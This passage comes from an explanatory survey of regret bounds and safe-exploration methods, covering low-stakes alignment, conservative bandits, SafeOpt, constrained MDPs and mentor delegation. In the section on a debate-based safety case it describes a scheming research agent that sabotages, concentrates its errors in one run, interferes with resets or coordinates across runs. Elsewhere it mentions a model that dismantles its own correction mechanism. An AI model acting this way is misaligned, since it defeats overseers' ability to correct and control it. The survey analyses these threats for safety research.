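The guarantee is useful in the first case, although it takes 100,000 retraining periods to reach that point, or about 11 years if the developers retrain the system every hour. It is useless in the second case, because the bound stays below the total only while $\rho$ is less than 10, so the worst single decision must matter less than ten ordinary ones combined.

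The factor $k$ is larger than it needs to be. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, report that for a fixed delay the best rate for convex losses is of order $\sqrt{kT}$, not $k\sqrt{T}$. Running $k$ copies of the learner in rotation achieves this rate. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions and has its feedback before its next turn, so the total regret is of order $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$. The bound in the first case then falls to about 316,000, or 0.3% of the total. In the second it falls to about 316 billion, still more than 3,000 times the total. Ryabchenko and colleagues assume that the losses are fixed in advance, which isn't true when decisions change the world, so these smaller figures may be attainable but haven't been proved for this setting.

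Delay does less harm when the data come from a fixed distribution. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones. A deployed system is closer to the adversarial case, since it is retrained to cope with changing inputs.

Ryabchenko and colleagues measure delay by the number of predictions the learner makes before the feedback arrives. On that measure, a system that works ten times faster has ten times the delay, even if its developers retrain it on the same schedule.

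### When the training signal is wrong

So far the argument has assumed a perfect training objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, drops that assumption. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Two copies of the model debate whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the developers train the model on the result throughout deployment.

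If the trained system still makes mistakes in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the regret bound becomes $O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T)$. The second term grows linearly, so average regret no longer goes to zero. With $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the second term adds 1 million to the 10 million in the first case above, and it becomes the larger term after 10 billion decisions.

Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions, $Z$, the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. They assume that every error has the worst possible effect, because a scheming agent might err exactly where the judge can't catch it. Suppose $Z$ is 30, a run has 10,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%. A run then averages 10 bad actions, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But an agent that can choose when to err could concentrate its errors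 in one run. Over 1,000 runs, the same average rate permits 10,000 errors, so every action in one run could be bad.

The proposed safeguards are to keep retraining the agent and to reset its isolated data centre after each run, so that errors can't build up. Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might interfere with the reset, or coordinate across separate runs without communicating. They don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they say that two of its four main claims fail outright when a few errors can do great harm.

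### Harm in many small pieces

Christiano himself raises the objection that low stakes can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. AI systems could ruin such a world a little at a time if people didn't understand what each step was doing. He treats finding an objective that detects this harm as the problem that remains once sudden disasters are set aside. A regret bound can't help with that problem, because if each of a million steps does harm worth 1 and the training signal scores them all as harmless, the measured regret is zero.

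A second objection is that a catastrophe can have many preconditions. Suppose it requires 100 conditions, each harmless by itself. Because $U_t$ is calculated assuming good decisions afterwards, the first 99 steps lose nothing and the last step accounts for the whole loss. So $\rho$ is as large as the catastrophe, and the problem is not low-stakes. Spreading the loss across the steps is difficult. Even if each missing condition has an even chance of coming about by accident later, the last step still accounts for half of the expected loss and the one before it for a quarter.

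Imitation learning has a related problem. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) trains a learner on the costs that an expert would incur after each action, and warns that these may be far too optimistic if the expert is much better than the learner can become. For example, the learner may prefer a short, narrow road because the expert could drive it safely, even if the learner can't. In Christiano's setting, $U_t$ is likewise calculated as if the system had an aligned successor, which it may not have.

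In an earlier discussion of Christiano's training proposals, a critic argued that small decisions can't be scored separately, because a wrong character in a program matters only if the program has no other error. The critic also argued that an AI system's mistakes are likely to be correlated. Christiano replied that one should score each decision by its marginal effect, and that an overseer can penalise the first mistake by looking ahead to what a trained system would have achieved. He added that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties. This last point addresses the worry about competitiveness better than the worry about correlated mistakes.

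### Failure after deployment

Christiano agrees that an online guarantee provides little assurance about a system that has stopped learning. After deployment, the system could perform arbitrarily badly until someone supplies corrective data, which is generally impossible after a catastrophic failure. The hard case, as he describes it, is a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

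One questioner asked whether a system could use up its permitted regret in training and make almost no mistakes afterwards. Christiano called this extremely infeasible, because it would require knowing the exact bound and finding every possible mistake in advance. The questioner then pointed out that if regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong. Christiano agreed, and said you would have to ask 1,001 times to be sure of one good answer, which would probably still be a tiny part of all training.

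That reply makes sense for testing whether another model is safe, which is the use he had in mind. If 10% of the tests don't work, the developers can run more, but a system that acts in the world doesn't have that option.

The questioner's last worry was that the unused regret might be incurred later, when AI systems think so much faster than people that human feedback arrives too late. In the formula, $k$ would then be enormous. Christiano agreed that this could happen with any machine learning system. But he thought that if his wider method worked at all, the human part could more likely than not be reduced to simple questions or eliminated.

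### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano had already proposed a different model for high stakes in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. The learner acts in episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a single catastrophic episode means failure. He scores the learner separately on the probability of catastrophe and on the total reward if there is none, and compares it with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

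During training, but not while acting, the learner can show an oracle any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and find out whether it is catastrophic. The oracle gives the learner knowledge it couldn't safely gain by trial, which is how the model avoids the Heaven or Hell problem.

With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple procedure before each episode would be enough.

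1. Run the learner in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.

The number of restarts is limited by the number of episodes plus the time a competent learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy. The search is the obstacle, because if the environment can send one of two signals in each of 50 rounds, there are about $10^{15}$ sequences to try.

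Adversarial training replaces the search with a second AI system that plays the role of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. It may miss situations that are hard to fake. For example, a model could wait for a public record that will exist in a few years but that no one can forge today. Christiano thought adversarial training had serious problems and would not be enough on its own.

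A commenter objected to the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, since an environment could produce a disaster regardless of the policy. The definition of catastrophe largely answers this objection by counting an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision on plausible observations. But the oracle must then recognise terrible decisions, and a capable system's worst actions may look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

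### The estimates a user would need

Anyone who wants to rely on a low-stakes bound has to put numbers on the following.

1. The worst single decision, $\rho$, in units of an ordinary one. The estimate has to describe the world with the system already running in it, because a training method can itself raise the stakes. Christiano's answer to that concern was that a method which creates high stakes can't then assume them away.
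2. The delay, $k$, counted in decisions by all copies of the system. It runs from the mistake to the first corrected version, so it includes the time people take to notice. If they discover a kind of harm only after a year, $k$ is a year's decisions.
3. The number of decisions, $T$. When an ordinary decision is worth 1, $\rho k$ must be well below $\sqrt{T}$.
4. The share of decisions that the training signal gets wrong, and whether those errors could combine.
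5. The constant hidden in $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$. Christiano gives none, and a constant of 10 would raise the bound in the first case to everything at stake.

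## Giving the learner safety information in advance

The Heaven or Hell proof applies to a learner that starts with no information about which actions are dangerous, but designers can often supply some. They may know one safe action, how much results can differ between similar actions, or which slopes a robot could climb back up. A learner can also ask for information during the run, but the methods here use information supplied before the first round, and their guarantees depend on the quality of that information.

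### A safe default action

A company may want to test new designs for its website without ever falling far behind what the current design would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, model this as a bandit problem with a default arm, whose mean reward $\mu_0$ the learner knows, and $K$ other arms with unknown means between 0 and 1. At every round $t$, the learner's expected reward so far must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned:

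$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for all } t$$

Here $I_s$ is the arm the learner played in round $s$. The left side minus the right side is the budget, and each play of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. The learner runs a version of UCB. Before it plays the arm with the highest score, it computes the lowest budget that its confidence intervals allow after that play. If that budget is below zero, it plays the default instead.

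Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the company accepts a loss of 10%. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. A new arm might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. In the table, every new arm is assumed to earn nothing.

| After round | Latest plays | Reward at worst | Required reward | Budget |
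|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | default, nine times | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | a new arm | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 19 | default, nine times | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | a new arm | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

Experiments use less of the budget as evidence accumulates. With four new arms, a 99% guarantee and the paper's simplest confidence interval, an arm that averages 0.6 counts as earning nothing for roughly its first 110 plays. After about 2,600 plays, its lower confidence limit passes 0.45 and playing it no longer uses the budget.

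The constraint adds regret of order $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor, so halving the permitted loss doubles the added regret. Wu and colleagues compare this with accumulating the whole budget first and then running UCB without restriction, which multiplies the entire regret bound by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example. They also prove that added regret of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the budget test and to the choice of arms can significantly improve performance.

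If the designer understates the default's reward, the learner can break the real limit without detecting it. Suppose the designer enters 0.3 when the default earns 0.5 and every other arm earns 0.4. The other arms then appear better than the default, so the learner plays them nearly all the time and gives up 20% of the company's revenue, twice the 10% limit. Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates the default's reward during learning and allows for the highest plausible value, with a regret bound of the same order.

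The more serious assumption is that the default keeps working. If the new arm in round 10 takes the website down for good, the default also earns nothing from then on. The budget falls by 0.45 in every later round, and the learner cannot rebuild it. The rule covered only the loss of one round's revenue, because an experiment in the model can lose no more than that.

The constraint also applies to the running total, so a long safe record can allow a long bad stretch later. A learner that has played only the default for a million rounds has a budget of 50,000, enough to cover more than 100,000 consecutive rounds with no reward.

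### A safe starting set and a limit on change

A running total is the wrong measure for a doctor who is choosing settings for an implanted spinal stimulator, because good results yesterday don't make a painful setting acceptable today. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, require every single setting that the learner tries to score at least a threshold $h$. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with one or more settings that the designer knows to be safe and a number $L$ that limits how fast the score can change. Two settings at distance $d$ can differ in score by at most $Ld$. A setting $x$ with score $f(x)$ therefore proves another setting $x'$ safe if

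$$f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

Suppose a dial has nine settings, the threshold is 0, $L$ is 1, and the designer knows that setting 1 is safe.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The score of 2 at setting 1 proves that settings 2 and 3 are safe. Setting 2 also scores 2, which proves that setting 4 is safe too. The expansion stops at setting 4, because its score of 0.5 is compatible with a score of −0.5 at setting 5. The learner never tries settings 6 to 9, although all four are safe and setting 9 is the best on the dial. It would also stop at setting 4 if setting 5 had a harmless score of 0.3.

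Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lower end of a confidence interval in place of $f(x)$. It gets the intervals from a Gaussian process, a probability model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. In each round, it lists the settings that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best, then tries whichever has the most uncertain score. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries a setting below the threshold and eventually finds one whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can reach from its starting set.

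The theorem compares the learner with the best reachable setting, which scores 2 in the example, rather than the best safe setting, which scores 3. Sui and colleagues justify this choice by pointing out that no learner with the same information and accuracy could prove that the settings outside the reachable set are safe. But this learner would satisfy the guarantee even if it never got past setting 5 and so scored 1 less than the best safe setting in every round, forever.

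The designer has to choose the limit $L$, and an error in either direction causes problems. If the designer enters 0.4 instead of 1, the first score of 2 seems to prove that everything up to setting 6 is safe, including setting 5. If the designer enters 3, the learner can't prove that even setting 2 is safe, so it never leaves setting 1. The method also needs a measure of distance on which similar actions have similar results. "Restart" and "force" may be neighbouring buttons on a control panel, and a bound on the difference between their results would have to be large enough to allow for the destruction of the machine.

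SafeOpt assumes that decisions don't change the learner's situation, so it can't account for a setting that scores well now but leads to a bad situation later. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the method to MDPs in which each action has one possible outcome, and tests it on a rover that explores an unknown map. In these MDPs, the learner also needs to be able to get back from wherever it goes.

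### A belief about the world that leaves a way back

The requirement of a way back comes from Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They give the learner a belief, meaning a probability for each MDP that might be the real one, and a home state. Someone may recall the learner at a random time. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $p$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

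$$\Pr(\text{the learner reaches home after the recall}) \ge p$$

where the probability covers both chance in the environment and uncertainty about which MDP is real. In a communicating MDP every exploration policy meets this condition, because the learner can always get home eventually.

The definition requires a single return policy that works across the possible worlds. Suppose a robot can enter a room with two exits. One leads home and the other down a shaft, and the robot can't tell which is which. Every possible world has a way home, but the robot has only a 0.5 chance of finding it, so entering the room isn't safe at level 0.9.

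It also isn't enough to average the possible worlds into a single model. Suppose a gate behind the robot either always opens or has jammed for good, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps pushing gets through almost surely, even though its real chance is one half. Listing the safe actions isn't enough either, because an action with a 1% risk of disaster each time is safe at level 0.9 if the robot takes it ten times but clearly unsafe if it takes it a thousand times.

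Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, and the proof uses 3-SAT, the same problem that made the control panel with one-way switches hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The condition still uses the averaged model, but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. In one of their tests, a move east has a 20% chance of closing the way back. The penalty makes the method treat that risk as about 40%, so it rejects some moves that are safe enough.

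They also simulated a rover on real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The last column shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

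The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon drove into a crater and couldn't get out. With the simple averaged model, requiring a 0.98 chance of being able to return worked no better than having no requirement. So the safety condition can increase learning in a world with traps, although the best result in the table came from allowing a 30% chance of no return.

The safety level applies to each plan rather than to the whole expedition, because the published algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home. Two steps that are each 98% reversible may leave only a 96% chance of getting back to the original start, and 35 such steps could leave less than an even chance. This is the worst case, since most steps on flat ground are fully reversible, but the designer still can't calculate the total risk from $p$.

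The calculated safety is only as accurate as the learner's belief. If a rover's belief wrongly implies that it can climb 15-degree slopes, it will drive into craters with a calculated safety of 98%. The state must also include everything that matters. If it leaves out a window, a robot that breaks the window and goes back to its dock counts as having returned home. Moldovan and Abbeel prove no regret bound, and one would be hard to get because a learner that must always be able to return also avoids good changes that are permanent. In Heaven or Hell, for example, it could not enter Heaven even if it knew which action led there.

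### Reversibility learned from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, try to do without a belief about the world. They train a neural network on pairs of observations from recorded runs to predict which observation came first. A broken vase always appears after the intact vase, so the network soon learns to predict that order with high confidence. If a door appears open before closed as often as the reverse, the network can't reliably predict the order, which suggests that closing the door is reversible.

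The learner can use these predictions to reduce the reward for any change that looks hard to undo, or to reject actions that look hard to undo and draw again until one passes a threshold. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend rejection where safety comes first. In simple simulated tasks, rejection produced controllers that never failed.

The network's target, $\bar\varphi$, is the probability that the original state comes after the new one when both appear in a run. The main theorem shows that the chance of returning to the original state under the policy that produced the data is at most $2\bar\varphi$. If $\bar\varphi$ is 0.01, for example, that chance is at most 2%. A high value doesn't prove that an action is reversible, because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

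A low score also doesn't rule out that a better policy could reverse the action. To relate the score to what other policies can do, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the policy that generated the data takes every action with probability above some $\rho$. If some policy can certainly reverse an action within $K$ steps, that action's score is then at least $\rho^K/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $K = 3$, this bound is 0.0005. With $K = 10$ it is $5 \times 10^{-11}$, which is far too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic amount of data.

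Unlike a Bayesian belief, which can include a danger that nobody has encountered, the network has to learn each kind of damage from records in which it happened. If no run in the data contains "force", the network has no pair of observations showing the machine breaking. The records can come from a simulator or from other machines, but if they come from the learner's own experience, the learner has to break things first. Plaut and colleagues note that the method has no formal regret guarantee.

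*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises two further design choices. First, the network compares only observations within a fixed number of steps, so if that window is 10 steps and a repair takes 50, a repairable fault looks permanent. Second, the same threshold applies to every state, and designers have to retune it for each environment. The paper's method instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility within a chosen number of steps and adds an explicit rollback to an earlier state. Rollback works only if someone can restore that earlier state, in which case the state the learner had reached was not a trap.

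### Cost limits that allow violations to cancel

The constraint in a constrained MDP, or CMDP, is often an upper limit on expected cost. A designer who sets this limit tells the learner what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable, but not which actions cause it. A guarantee therefore has to bound how often the learner exceeds the limit while it finds out.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study episodes of $H$ rounds with a reset before each one. If $C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the learner's policy in episode $k$ and $b$ is the limit, the summed violation over $K$ episodes is

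$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(C(\pi_k) - b\big)\right]_+$$

where the plus sign replaces a negative total with zero. Because the sum comes first, a cautious episode can cancel a reckless one. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 expected crashes per episode. All three learners below have a summed violation of zero over 100 episodes.

| Expected crashes per episode | Episodes over the limit |
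|---|---|
| 0.01 in every episode | 0 |
| 0.02 in half of the episodes, 0 in the rest | 50 |
| 1 in a single episode, 0 in the rest | 1 |

The last learner is certain to crash and still gets a perfect score. Averaging is reasonable for fuel use, where saving some today makes up for using more yesterday, but it makes no sense for a crash that destroys the car.

Many earlier guarantees don't keep the summed violation at zero. Liu and colleagues list several algorithms for which it may grow as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the machine with three states and two actions, with episodes of 10 rounds and a cost of 1 for each breakdown, the bound allows about 735,000 excess breakdowns in a million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. In 100 million episodes it allows about 7.3 million, ten times as many, even though the average per episode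 is a tenth as large.

A sublinear bound on constraint violations lets the total violation grow without limit, just as a sublinear regret bound does for regret, so moving the harm from the reward into a separate constraint doesn't fix the problem.

### Cost limits that hold in every episode

Liu and colleagues replace the sum with the stricter requirement that, with high probability, $C(\pi_k) \le b$ in every episode. The learner must be given a strictly safe policy in advance, one whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the limit $b$. Learning proceeds in two stages.

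1. It repeats the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $b$.
2. From then on, it considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Among these it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

With high probability the learner never exceeds the limit, and its regret still grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. The regret bound is also proportional to $1/(b-c_0)$, because a learner with less slack $b-c_0$ can explore less.

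The initial stage can be very long. Suppose the machine's limit is 0.5 expected breakdowns per episode, the safe policy is to always play "steady", and the run lasts 100 million episodes. If the guarantee has a 1% chance of failing, the learner repeats the safe policy for roughly 48 million episodes before it tries anything else.

A limit of 0.5 is also extremely loose. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so a 99% chance of no breakdown in a million episodes would again require a limit of about $10^{-8}$ per episode. The initial stage would then last more than $10^{23}$ episodes, because its length grows with the square of $1/(b-c_0)$.

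The rule fails if the designer is wrong about the safe policy. Suppose the designer believes that the policy never causes a breakdown, but it actually causes 0.8 per episode, above the limit of 0.5. The pessimistic estimate then stays above the midpoint of 0.25, so the learner never moves on to the second stage. It repeats the unsafe policy for the whole run because the rule lets it move on only after the policy is shown to be safe.

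If the designer knows only that some strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, a second algorithm can tighten the limit at first and gradually relax it. This keeps the summed violation below a constant that doesn't depend on $K$. Episodes below the limit can again cancel out violations in other episodes, and the constant can be large. For the machine with a limit of 0.5, its main term is above 20 million even with constant factors and logarithms left out.

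Plaut and colleagues single out one other paper with guarantees of this kind, by Stradi and colleagues in 2024. They report that both papers' guarantees require a strictly safe policy, periodic resets and observed costs. Like UCBVI's guarantee, these rely on someone else to repair the machine between episodes. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier algorithm that has zero violation without resets, but its learner must know all the transition probabilities, and therefore where the traps are, from the start.

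Yu and colleagues need neither the resets nor the known transition probabilities, but their result holds only for weakly communicating CMDPs. Their $T^{2/3}$ bound is again on the sum of violations, so good rounds can offset bad ones. Ignoring constants, it allows a total violation of 10,000 over a million rounds and a million over a billion rounds.

The algorithm learns how much caution it needs by violating the constraint. It divides the run into blocks of $T^{1/3}$ rounds and penalizes violations, raising the penalty after a block that falls short of the safety requirement and lowering it after one that exceeds it. The designer doesn't need to know a safe policy, but must know the margin $\gamma$ by which some policy meets the requirement. The algorithm also needs the bias spans of an optimal policy for both reward and safety.

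The margin matters because the algorithm caps the penalty for violating the requirement at $2/\gamma$. If the true margin is 0.01, the penalty needed to enforce the requirement may be as high as 100. A designer who believes the margin is 0.5 caps it at 4, which may be too low to stop the learner from violating the requirement for the rest of the run.

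## Letting the learner ask for help

Information given to the learner before the first round has to cover situations nobody has met yet. A supervisor can instead provide information when a situation arises, as a surgeon might by watching a surgical robot and taking over in difficult cases. In the theorems, the supervisor is a mentor who shows the learner what to do when asked. A learner that asked in every round could just copy the mentor, so the theorems also limit how often it may ask.

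### Delegation to a mentor who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for MDPs that may contain traps and have no resets. The learner starts with $N$ hypotheses that it considers equally likely, each specifying an MDP's transition probabilities and how a mentor behaves in it. In every round the learner either acts or delegates to the mentor, who acts in its place while the learner observes.

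The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling, which is also known as posterior sampling.

1. At the start of each block of rounds, the learner draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If the mentor would never take that action in the current state under one of them, the learner delegates.
3. After each round it updates its beliefs and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

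In Heaven or Hell, the two worlds are the hypotheses, and in each the mentor takes only the action that leads to Heaven. Whichever world the learner draws, the best action there is one the mentor would never take in the other world, so the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor's choice rules out one of the worlds, and the learner needs no more help.

Kosoy requires the mentor to be "sane". A sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it also has a probability above some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Such a mentor can still perform poorly. A bandit problem, for example, has no traps, so a mentor that picks arms at random is sane there, but a learner that always delegated to it would have linear regret. Kosoy's learner uses the mentor to find out which actions are safe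 and learns for itself which of them earn the most reward.

The bound is for discounted rewards. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the learner in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per round is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, the learner plans a million rounds ahead. Its total regret is about 32,000 and it delegates about 32 times, if we ignore constants.

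The factors left out are large. The full bound on average regret is

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ is roughly the number of rounds' reward that a recoverable error loses, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Suppose there are two actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and both $\bar t$ and $C$ are 1. With 10 hypotheses, the bound falls below 1, the highest possible average regret, only when the learner plans more than 55 million rounds ahead. With 100 hypotheses, this takes about 110 trillion rounds.

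### Why a small chance of a trap need not make regret linear

Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the mentor to make fatal mistakes, as long as worse actions are less likely. One reader objected that the learner's regret must then be linear. Such a mentor takes every action, including fatal ones, with positive probability. A learner that relies on this mentor therefore enters a trap with some probability $p > 0$, so its regret over $t$ rounds is at least of order $pt$.

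Kosoy replied that this argument applies to a single fixed policy judged over longer and longer periods. In her setting, the learner and the mentor both adjust their behaviour to the planning horizon $t$, so the probability $p(t)$ of entering a trap shrinks as $t$ grows. If $p(t)$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, the chance of a trap is 1% for a horizon of 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million. The expected loss rises from about 100 to about 1,000, but the loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

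The reply is correct, but the essay's theorem requires a mentor who almost never falls into a trap. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. For a horizon of a million rounds, the mentor's chance of taking the fatal action has to be below about $e^{-10{,}000}$, which nobody could verify for a human. The requirement on the other two actions is much weaker, since the mentor has to prefer the rewarding one by only a little over 1%. This mentor alone earns about half of the available reward, while the learner earns nearly all of it after delegating on the order of 10,000 times.

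The 2019 paper assumes that the mentor never makes a fatal mistake, and its delegation rule fails if this is even slightly untrue. The rule counts an action as safe if the mentor would ever take it, however rarely. If the mentor takes a fatal action once in a billion rounds, the learner may therefore take it at any time.

In a discussion of the essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy mentions two ways to relax the assumption. One is a version of the theorem that allows the mentor a small chance of causing lasting loss. The other, which she had not yet worked out, is to keep the learner's behaviour statistically close to the mentor's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constraint similar to the second is unreliable if the trusted policy is only a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

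Some risk remains even with a perfectly sane mentor, because misleading data can make the learner delete the true hypothesis. For a horizon of a million rounds, the threshold $\eta$ is of order 0.03, so with two hypotheses the learner could delete the true one in about 3% of runs. The threshold falls as the horizon grows, which makes the learner more cautious. The designer therefore has to choose the horizon before the learner starts.

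Michael Cohen, one of the researchers who showed that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, raised a different objection. He was responding to an earlier version of the theorem, from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). Part of the proof assumes that the learner can reach every state from the start state, and Cohen thought this limited the result to ergodic MDPs. The assumption is weaker than ergodicity because it doesn't require a way back. Heaven or Hell satisfies it even though the learner can't leave Hell.

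The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the paper in *New paper* (2019), also describes a variant in which the learner can deal with catastrophes that the mentor couldn't handle alone. This matters because there may be no mentor who already knows how to avoid every disaster.

### Rollouts and pessimism

Also in 2019, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues studied a learner that asks for rollouts, which are sample runs from its current state. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound depends on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret bound and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to $T$, so the result is most useful when irreversible errors are fairly mild.

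In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy that earns the most reward under the worst of them. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes defers to a mentor, though less and less often over time. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an unprecedented event, and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues group the second guarantee with others that judge the learner from the situation its past actions have led to. Protection against permanent damage therefore has to come from the first guarantee.

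### Using answers from similar situations

Kosoy's learner must have the true world on its list, and updating beliefs over a long list is slow. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues use similarity between situations instead of such a list. Each payoff is again the chance of surviving a round, and regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the learner's. The learner's only feedback is the mentor's action in the rounds when it asks for help.

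A situation $x$ is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, or in other words a list of $n$ numbers. Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action there and $\mu_t$ for the payoff in round $t$. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side compares what the mentor would do in $x$ with what the mentor did in $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ are close together, copying the mentor's action from $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$.

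Suppose a stalled machine has a temperature reading between 0 and 1, and the learner can either restart it at once or let it cool first. The mentor restarts it at readings up to 0.6. If $L$ is 1, a learner that restarts the machine at 0.605 because the mentor did so at 0.6 adds at most half a percentage point of risk. But if a restart at any reading above 0.6 always destroyed the machine, no value of $L$ would be large enough, because readings on either side of 0.6 can be arbitrarily close together.

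In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the situation would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. This is true, but whoever builds the description, or the detector that measures distances, then has to capture where the risk jumps.

The learner needs some assumption of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can do this in general with a sublinear number of questions.

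### When a mentor and local generalization are not enough

If the learner asks a sublinear number of questions, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the horizon grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is certain not to. This theorem holds even when the situations are random points between 0 and 1 and the learner knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance. To avoid this result, the learner has to keep asking in a constant share of rounds.

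The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe everywhere. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises towards the middle as steeply as $L$ allows. The safe action can differ from one section to the next, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

For example, suppose the horizon is a million rounds, $L$ is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. If there are 10,000 sections, the learner never asks in at least 9,000 of them and has to guess there, so about 450,000 of its actions are wrong. A wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000, but the risks add up to about 11, and the learner's chance of survival is about one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

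The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. The learner could ask once in each section if there were fewer than 1,000. With a million sections, the steepness limit would make each risk so small that even a learner that guesses would survive about 88% of the time.

The mentor in this proof can follow any pattern over the 10,000 sections. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm can learn. There are two common measures of how hard a class is to learn.

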